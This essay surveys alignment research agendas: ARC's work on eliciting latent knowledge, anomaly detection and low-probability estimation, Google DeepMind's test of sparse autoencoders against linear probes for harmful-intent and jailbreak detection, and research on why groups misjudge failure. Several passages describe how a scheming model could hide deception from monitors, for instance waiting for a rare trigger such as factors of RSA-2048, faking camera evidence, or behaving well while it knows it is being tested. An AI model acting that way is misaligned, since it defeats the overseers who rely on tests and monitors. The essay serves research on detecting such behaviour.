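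### One programme or a series of failures?

A sceptic could describe these years as one failure after another. Christiano found a problem with amplification, then one with imitative generalization. ARC broke its own proposals for ELK, and then its new method lost to an older one. But at each step the researchers also kept something:

| Change | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification to imitative generalization | People supervising AI with the help of AI assistants | The hope that splitting up tasks would reveal everything a system knows |
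| Imitative generalization to ELK | Both earlier ideas, as parts of a larger plan | The hope that people could use any good predictive picture to answer ordinary questions |
| Proposals for ELK to heuristic explanations | The problem itself and the worst-case standard | Most of the proposed ways to train an honest reporter |
| Anomaly detection to low probability estimation (an addition) | The search for explanations | The need for the model to report anything, since this use only requires a number |

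The plan in the ELK report is the strongest evidence for a single programme. Imitative generalization and amplification would extract the knowledge that a powerful system would otherwise have learned for itself. ELK would translate that knowledge into terms people understand, and people would then use the answers to judge which futures are safe. On this plan, Christiano kept his earlier ideas but had concluded that they wouldn't work without ELK. ARC's theory page similarly presents explanations as the most promising approach to its broader agenda, for which it refers readers to the ELK report.

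This reading fits the record of ARC's goals better, but the sceptic's version is closer to the truth about its methods, because ARC had not found one that met its own worst-case standard. Keeping the same goal also doesn't show that a group is making progress. A group that can always move to a deeper subproblem never has to admit failure, unless it says in advance what result would change its mind.

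ARC's hopes for 2022 were a partial check of this kind. By the end of that year, ARC had not solved ELK, but it had a new open problem and a proposal for how solving it could help with ELK. Whether this amounts to a clear sense of why ELK is hard is a matter of judgement.

### The October 2024 overview

In his October 2024 overview, Hilton set aside most of the approaches in the ELK report but still presented ELK as one of two central problems. The other is keeping a system aligned on unfamiliar inputs. He proposed using heuristic explanations for both, with anomaly detection as the main approach to ELK and low probability estimation as an approach to the second problem. He didn't say whether ELK had become more or less likely to be solvable, or revisit Christiano's odds from 2021.

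Elsewhere in the overview, Hilton reported that the independence method had failed to beat search. ARC listed several problems it had yet to solve. It had only an informal way to measure the quality of an explanation. It needed to focus on explaining dangerous behaviour, because explaining everything a model does would probably be too hard. Its approach also required every possible behaviour to have an explanation, and a counterexample could be a serious obstacle.

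A reader of the overview objected that ARC was relying too heavily on heuristic explanations. The reader thought they were worth studying, but saw little evidence that a general theory of independence was the right foundation for understanding neural networks. He or she compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that a theory of all physics can be developed from his ideas about cellular automata, simple grids that change according to fixed rules. Such a theory might exist, but drawing a diagram with cellular automata at the bottom doesn't show that it does.

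An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on explanations began, and did not claim to have fully answered it. The researcher defended looking for a mathematical account of explanation, partly because less formal attempts to understand networks had rarely beaten simple methods on practical tasks. But they were much less committed to the particular list of properties an estimator should satisfy, and thought ARC had spent too much time on it. This admits a mistake more clearly than anything in the overview, and it concerns the newer research on explanations rather than ELK. ARC has since changed its agenda again, and now says the overview leaves out much of what it considers central.

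## ARC: a former researcher's doubts and the narrower bet of 2026

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed the plan would work. Later that year he explained why in three forum posts. ARC supported him in writing them and announced them on its blog, although much of what he wrote was negative.

Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He knew this might sound overconfident, but with so much at stake, any higher figure would have persuaded him to stay. His 0% is therefore better read as strong doubt than as a careful forecast. He also admitted that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, who knew the plan best, thought about it, so he may have missed answers that ARC already had. But if a full-time researcher couldn't follow the plan after a year,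 outsiders had little chance of judging it.

### Deciding what to explain

At the time, ARC planned to build an explanation of a model while developers trained it. A program would search for the explanation, and no person would need to understand the result. ARC based this plan on the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. But ARC couldn't find a simple explanation for the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about square grids of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true.

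Matolcsi worried more about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The reason lies in American politics, but the model has learned only that one word tends to follow the other. Under its program, ARC would have to accept such facts without explaining them. But if it could also accept "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact about the data, it would miss the deception it wants to catch.

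The program would also have a limited computing budget. Suppose a model has learned, as separate facts, that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. An explanation that derives both from gravity would seem better, so the program might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people.

### False alarms and rare triggers

In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi returned to the guarded vault. ARC hoped to raise an alarm whenever the cameras showed the diamond for an unusual reason. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system fights them off with a swarm of its own. The diamond really is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training. Matolcsi doubted any method could treat this as normal and still flag a hacked camera. His colleagues agreed there would be false alarms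 but expected them only in outlandish cases, while he feared that even a new type of drill might set one off.

ARC's best idea for separating the two cases was that faked evidence is fragile. If an AI system has hacked every camera and someone undoes half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty stand. If the system has really locked the door, undoing half of its actions may let the robber in, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi found this clever, but it fails when the robber also tries to hack the cameras. Undoing half of the system's defences then lets the robber reach some of the cameras, so the pictures disagree and a system that really protected the diamond appears to have faked them. ARC had no solution to this.

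The third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, is about disasters too rare to show up in tests. A scheming model might wait to act until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Any test inputs ARC could describe in advance would include the right factors so rarely that training the model to reduce the estimated probability of disaster would change nothing. ARC also accepted this problem, and hoped that more sophisticated versions of the method would solve it.

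### Which objections ARC accepted

Hilton replied in 2025, and Christiano in 2026.

| Objection | Hilton's answer | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts have no explanation inside the model | Conceded that no realistic use of the research can avoid the problem | Only facts about outside data need special treatment, and the program should prefer simple ones |
| A limited search may explain the wrong things | Agreed that the aim was daunting, but still found it promising | The new plan mostly avoids the problem |
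| Anomaly detection will raise false alarms | Named it among the three objections that worried him most | Gave no worked-out answer |
| Very rare triggers will escape the estimate | Named it among the same three | Did not cover it in his comment |

Hilton first argued that ARC could aim for a theory of explanation that works on neural networks and settle the applications later. Matolcsi replied that even this theory would run into facts that nobody can explain. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought it easier to begin with purely mathematical cases, but saw some value in working on both at once.

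Christiano's answers depend on a redesign. ARC now hopes to learn one explanation of the whole model, with about as many parameters as the model, and to pair it with an estimator that becomes more accurate the longer it runs. The explanation can then leave out unimportant details, because the estimator can work them out when needed. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the data is simple, but the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a program biased toward simple facts should search for an explanation of it instead of accepting it.

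This answer is reasonable in theory, but nobody has built the program. Christiano wrote that real-world data was not ARC's main focus, and that ARC could test the idea once it was able to explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

### The matching sampling principle

Much of ARC's newer research starts from a conjecture about a more modest task, estimating a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any desired accuracy, some method that reads the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) should do at least as well with the same amount of computation. In its basic form, the principle is about average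 performance over networks with random weights. For a trained network, ARC expects the method to also need an explanation gathered during training.

ARC calls such methods "mechanistic". Hilton presented the principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability in his talk *Low probability estimation*, but Mike Winer admitted in his 2026 overview for ARC that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low error in general. This matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well on every input a tester tries.

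Winer's example asks how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Ten is 2 × 5, so it has two and counts as even. Twelve is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three and counts as odd. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i is even in this sense and −1 if it is odd. The goal is to estimate the average:

S = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(i)

A person who samples m numbers adds up their scores and divides by m. The mechanistic method instead assumes that even and odd are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore starts from an estimate of zero, and checking a number changes only that number's contribution. So the method adds up the same scores but divides by 2³⁰.

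Suppose both methods check the same 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic method is then roughly a thousand times more accurate, but almost all of that advantage comes from the two assumptions rather than the checking.

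The mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate if its assumptions are bad. If 60% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, S would be 0.2. A sample would soon reveal this, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero. ARC claims that such an imbalance would have a reason, and that someone could give the method that reason as advice. In this case, mathematicians have proved that even and odd counts balance out but not that the scores are independent, though Winer notes that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

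### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried this on simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, and replaces negative totals with zero. The team's method calculates how the distribution of possible inputs changes from one layer to the next, without running any input through the network. It describes the distribution using summary figures called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how values vary together, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

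The team proved that their method is faster than sampling when the network has a fixed number of layers and is wide enough. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width, or the number of values in each layer. The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof replaces the cut-off at zero with a polynomial, so the team tested the original networks experimentally.

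At a width of 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same computation for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c × (L/n)^K

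where L is the number of hidden layers, K is the highest order tracked, and c depends only on K. Going from two layers to eight multiplies this limit by 4^K, or 64 when K is 3.

The results on rare events bear more directly on safety. With enough computation to run a network about 5,700 times, sampling gives a worse estimate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every other method tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is much better than the result of ARC's 2024 experiment, in which search outperformed its method. But that experiment used trained language models, while the new one used random networks, which have learned nothing and so have no hidden plan for the method to miss.

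Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply to random weights and training makes the weights less random. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and overheads take up much of the current code's running time, though the team expects better programming to remove them.

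### The estimation contest

At the end of May 2026, ARC opened a contest to improve on these methods, acknowledging that they break down as networks get deeper. Entrants receive a random network's weights and may use any method, including sampling, to estimate its average outputs with limited computation. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, planned $80,000 in prizes for the most accurate entries in the final phase and $20,000 for the best new idea.

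The networks changed from phase to phase. The last column shows the ratio in the conjectured error limit.

| Phase | Width (n) | Hidden layers (L) | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Phase 1 was therefore the hardest test for ARC's approach. Phase 2 has the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which ARC had already beaten sampling, so a good result there would show less about depth than its 16 layers suggest.

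The public entries are consistent with this. In Phase 1, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported an error about 2.7 times lower than a random-sampling benchmark, or 4.2 times lower after the contest's adjustment for unused computation. The entry used the same fixed set of well-spread inputs for every network, so it beat random sampling without using the weights to choose them. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, but ARC also conjectures more broadly that mechanistic methods can match any procedure, which would include this one. In Phase 2, *Everything we tried* (504aldo) described a one-person entry in about tenth place that used ARC's method with third-order cumulants and a quarter of the allowed computation.

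These scores are provisional, because AIcrowd awards the prizes after a private test on new networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set the closing date at 17 October, four weeks later than first planned. Outsiders can still follow this part of ARC's work unusually well. A single update to jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) added 14 more write-ups by participants.

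### What was still missing

A trained network differs from a random one because it has learned something, and ARC needs a way to describe what it has learned. Winer discusses AlphaZero, which learned to play games without human examples. In principle, a short program could describe the trained network completely by specifying the rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random starting point. But running that program would mean repeating the training. ARC's tentative idea is to use a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

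Winer conceded that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks that the group uses as test cases. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while today's largest models have trillions. In a comment beneath *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone and that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

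ARC also plans to watch a model's training rather than study only the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, and a finished network might be just as unreadable. Matolcsi had pointed out that if a company kept building on a model it had trained years earlier, there would be no early training left to watch. He understood ARC to accept that this could make the plan unworkable.

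Anomaly detection was in the worst state. Winer could not say even roughly how it would work, and doubted that anyone else at ARC could spell it out. Nobody had turned the hope into a precise conjecture. Other researchers had tested simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks, but none that worked for every model and task. Matolcsi's objection about false alarms still stands, mainly because there is no method yet to test it on.

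### Forecasts and a condition for failure

Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which his announcement mentions. His plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training.

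Christiano's estimate of about 10% is for ARC's most ambitious goals, which are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, do the same for models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't. His 20–30% is the chance that existing methods will "break down" before broadly superhuman AI, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. The other 70–80% also includes takeovers, because he thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent one.

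Christiano's forecast of a significant chance that ARC will recognise a failure within 6–12 months is some check on the endless move to new subproblems. It also lets outsiders learn something if ARC does not give up. Let s be the chance that a doomed agenda is recognised as such within a year, and suppose that ARC would never give up on one that was going to succeed. If a year passes and ARC has not given up, the chance of success rises from 10% to

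0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s))

This is 12% if s is 0.2, 18% if s is 0.5 and 36% if s is 0.8. Christiano's "significant" could mean any of these, so we can't tell from his forecast how encouraged anyone should be.

The condition is also vague. Christiano called the bet specific and falsifiable but did not say which result would show that it had failed. Such a result is hard to derive from the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good method exists. Failing to find the method for a year doesn't refute that claim. Christiano did say that ARC would give up on any method that scales worse than training does, but ARC could drop several methods on those grounds and still keep the agenda. Since he leads ARC, he would also be the one to declare that his own bet had failed.

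ARC could already set itself a stricter test that anyone could check. It could promise to reconsider the agenda unless, by a date in 2027, it can beat sampling on random networks with 32 layers and a width of 256, and can estimate the accuracy of every AlgZoo model at least as well as sampling does. But ARC might miss such a target for a reason that has little to do with the larger plan, and so risk abandoning work that might have succeeded. Winer's red flag has no date, and his overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog in mid-November 2026.

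## Google DeepMind: sparse autoencoders tested against a simpler method

ARC judges its newer methods by whether they beat random sampling, a simple baseline. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in a forum post that the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool their team had spent much of 2024 developing, had done worse than a much simpler method in a similar test. They announced that the team was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

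### The two methods

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. People can rarely tell what a single number means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry (a "latent") stands for one concept, so a request for help with a robbery might activate one latent for violence and another for money.

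McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard definition. If x is the list of activations, the SAE calculates

f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

Here f(x) records how active each latent is, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the latents. The function σ sets weak values to zero, and training adjusts the Ws and bs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

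The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn, so it may find some they hadn't thought of. But the formula doesn't reward latents for being understandable to people.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to detect one concept. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on examples with and without the concept, which takes little compute but requires them to know beforehand which concept they are looking for.

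### The experiment

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so the team tested SAEs on a practical task. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already help with some task of this kind. The task it chose was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a "jailbreak", text that tricks a model into complying.

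The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every activation, so it might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model with about 9 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested the classifiers on 1,014 similar examples and 3,850 examples from other sources. This second test set included harmless requests that look dangerous and used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

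Some examples contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting dangerous words. The unfamiliar set used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

| Classifier | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | Above 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
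| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | About 0.04–0.05 lower than on the originals |

Each linear probe score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

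The SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which made the test slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

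Smith and colleagues were not certain why the SAEs did worse than the simpler method. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE could do badly. Alternatively, these SAEs might have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, and better training could help. The team suspected a mixture of causes. They said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, so they did not claim that SAEs fail in principle.

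### What the team gave up

The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", but it expected to keep using SAEs, especially to explore puzzling behaviour in models. It thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and plausibly never would, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

The team also said it might return to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the main flaws of SAEs. Meanwhile, it planned to study models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models differ from one another.

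Smith and colleagues called the experiment's results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". In explaining the decision, they also cited other groups' disappointing attempts to use SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and they found it worrying that good applications were so rare.

Kantamneni and colleagues provided some of the other evidence. SAEs performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two studies are not fully independent. The lead authors had hoped SAEs would do better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results had initially tricked them, and that the gains disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong rival method.

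### Was it the right task?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, valued the experiment but thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Even if an SAE divided a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not perform better on new data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so its result is weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

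Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had found a classifier that relied on gender when it shouldn't. They looked through its latents and removed those related to gender, without using examples labelled by gender. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder ones.

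Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if a linear probe can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been happy with an SAE that came close to the probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks is right that the results for small groups of latents can't show whether the latents correspond to real concepts. The test on rebuilt activations is harder for him to explain, because the probe in that test could use everything the SAE had kept, not just a few latents, and still did worse on unfamiliar data. A perfect SAE would have lost nothing, so these SAEs had discarded useful information.

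Another commenter objected that the team had started with a human idea of harm and then looked for it inside the model. The model's concept of harm may be slightly different, so an SAE could find it correctly and still perform worse than the simpler method. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Marks also thought that some of the evidence should count against interpretability as a whole. If simple methods that require no understanding of a model keep working better, researchers need to understand the model for fewer problems.

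### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned away from the broader goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on specific tasks.

The team attributed part of its slow progress with SAEs to "significant tactical errors". It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents, but nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough or how much a small improvement mattered. The team thought it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

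Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model never misbehaved, but it was often aware that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this awareness by comparing the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple technique, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make such a task easier.

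The team's argument was only partly about time. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and gave particular weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years, but it thought frequent testing would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away. It could not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised Nanda's view more starkly, writing that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

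One critic replied that researchers can rarely explain in advance how a major scientific discovery will be useful, so a group that demands such explanations may never make such a discovery. The team had already partly conceded this. Its members disagreed about how much research should be driven by curiosity, but thought there was already too much curiosity-driven research because researchers enjoy it.

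Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller defence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He argued that a scheming model and an honest one may behave identically, so researchers may have to understand the mechanism to tell them apart. He also thought that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of AI.

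Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good tests. Researchers can remove everything from a network except the parts in their explanation and see whether what remains still performs the task. A well-known explanation from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each. Gao's team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models designed to be easy to understand, while the 2022 work explained an existing one. Every current method still scored zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of.

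A reader replied that no person could fully understand a large model because it contains too much detail about the world. The reader saw little reason to call Gao's approach ambitious if he would settle for a good approximation. Gao accepted that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. His argument is mostly about the goal of understanding networks, and he relied on methods other than the SAEs DeepMind had tested.

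### What happened to the tool

Less than three weeks after announcing its new approach, the DeepMind team released a much larger collection of SAEs and related tools. Its first collection (Google DeepMind, 2024) contained hundreds of SAEs for two models. The new collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), covered all sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

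In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that basic SAE research was no longer a priority, though the release could look like a reversal to an outsider. The team said it hoped the tools would be useful to others, and McDougall and colleagues said they were responding to a surge of research using SAEs. The release also included improvements that the March post had discussed, such as a penalty for latents that are active too often.

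Anthropic continued to use SAEs as well. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE features among the practical tools it had tried when investigating the model's behaviour. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic also used SAEs on Claude Mythos Preview and found latents it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to remain useful for this kind of exploration, but these examples don't show that they worked better than simpler tools.

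Later research mostly supports the team's mixed view. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering new ones, which would explain both the failures and the successes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. This supports the team's admission that how accurately an SAE rebuilds its input was a poor measure of success, though real language models may differ from the artificial data.

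### What an outsider can check

The groups' verdicts differ greatly in how much a reader has to take on trust.

| Verdict | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI on its 2017 directions | Little beyond the lack of published results | What the researchers tried and how it failed |
| MIRI on agent foundations | The published theorems and proofs | The forecast that further results would come too late |
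| Redwood on its classifier | The reported figures and examples of missed injuries | Which mistakes caused the weak results |
| ARC on its early ELK proposals | The reasoning behind each published counterexample | Why ARC stopped pursuing particular approaches |
| DeepMind on SAEs | Whether a linear probe beats SAEs on an open model | How much each piece of evidence influenced the decision |

ARC's counterexamples are also cheaper to check than Redwood's experiment, because checking them takes only careful thought, while a team repeating the experiment would have to pay people to write and label thousands of examples.

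DeepMind's comparison is much easier to repeat than Redwood's because the model, the original SAEs and most of the named datasets are public. It can't be repeated exactly, since the unfamiliar data included some of DeepMind's internal chat examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on many datasets and published their code.

An outsider can confirm that the linear probe outperformed the SAEs but still disagree with DeepMind's judgment that the field had invested too much in SAEs, because that judgment depends on what else researchers could have done with their time. The team's conditions for returning to SAE research are loose, because it did not say how much progress would count as significant. Still, anyone who thinks they have built a better SAE can compare it with a linear probe on harmful requests, whereas there is no similar published result for testing an improved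 version of MIRI's 2017 directions.

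## Why a group may misjudge its own failure

Outsiders can run their own version of DeepMind's comparison, but they depend on the original researchers for most of the other verdicts. Those researchers may give up too early or too late, understate or exaggerate the failure, or be right that the work failed but wrong about why.

Psychologists have studied some of these errors in students, online volunteers and scientists in other fields, but not in alignment researchers. The alignment groups' actions and statements are on record, but any claim that a particular bias influenced them is conjecture unless someone involved said so.

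### Giving up too late

A group that has spent three years on an agenda may find it harder to drop than a group that has spent three months. The money, time and effort already spent are sunk costs, which nobody can get back, so they shouldn't affect whether the group continues. That decision should depend only on what further work would require and achieve.

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on this. In it, 240 business students played the part of a manager. Some chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. They all saw how the divisions had done over the next five years, then split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most to the division chosen earlier when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly, a pattern psychologists call escalation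 of commitment.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people, using the same procedure and financial figures. The table shows how much people gave, out of $20 million, to the division that had received the first investment. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Good results | Bad results |
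|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice themselves | 11.5 | 8.4 |
| Inherited a colleague's choice | 9.0 | 7.0 |

People favoured their own choices, as Staw had found, but they invested less after bad results, whereas Staw had found that they invested more. After bad results, even people who had made the first choice gave it less than half the money. Nor did they favour their own choices more strongly after bad results than after good ones. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) reported no escalation among 365 participants, who put more into the more promising projects. FORRT's database entry on Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, reports mixed results from another replication.

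These experiments suggest that people are loyal to their own choices, but not that failure makes them more loyal. This loyalty may be reasonable, since someone who picked a division presumably saw merits in it, while someone who inherited the choice may never have agreed with it. Similarly, a research group has reasons for choosing its agenda, and one bad year doesn't refute all of them.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 estimates from earlier research and found that sunk costs influence people, by an amount that depends on the type of decision. It separated using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from putting more money into an unfinished project. A research agenda is more like the unfinished project, and studies of such decisions conflict. In one, people became steadily more willing to continue as they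 used up more of the budget. In another, players in a computer treasure hunt mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

Reluctance to abandon work it had already done may be one reason Redwood spent longer on its simpler adversarial training tasks than its adviser thought necessary, though he blamed part of the delay on the team's poor knowledge of earlier research.

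People can also become attached to an idea and judge new evidence in its favour. In experiments by Schultze (2012), people who had started a course of action interpreted information about it in a way that favoured further investment. This partly explained why they invested more than people who had not started it. Christiano shaped ARC's agenda and will also judge whether it has failed, so he could be prone to the same error.

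Departures can make a group more confident in its agenda without anyone changing their mind. Suppose four researchers give an agenda a 20% chance of success and a fifth gives it no chance. The average is 16%, but it rises to 20% when the doubter leaves. Something like this may have happened when David Matolcsi left ARC. The opposite may have happened at MIRI, which became more uniformly pessimistic about agent foundations when it parted with the team working on that agenda.

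Groups that depend on donors have another reason to delay bad news. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), a study of commercial lending, found that some bankers resisted giving struggling borrowers a worse risk rating when doing so could lead the bank to intervene, and committed more to those borrowers instead. A research group might similarly avoid calling a project a failure if that would cost it a grant. Soares's hopeful 2019 report on the 2017 directions appeared in a fundraising post, but he also admitted there that progress was slow.

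### Reputation and silence

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the benefits of "power poses", which she had helped to make famous. Her statement inspired Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues to ask other psychologists for similar statements about their own published findings. They accepted only cases in which the researcher took responsibility for a mistake in theory or method, and published 13 in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021).

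They also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. The people who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern for co-authors' feelings | 33% |
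| No suitable place to publish | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the sample does not represent scientists in general. But among these scientists, uncertainty was a much more common reason for silence than fear for their reputation.

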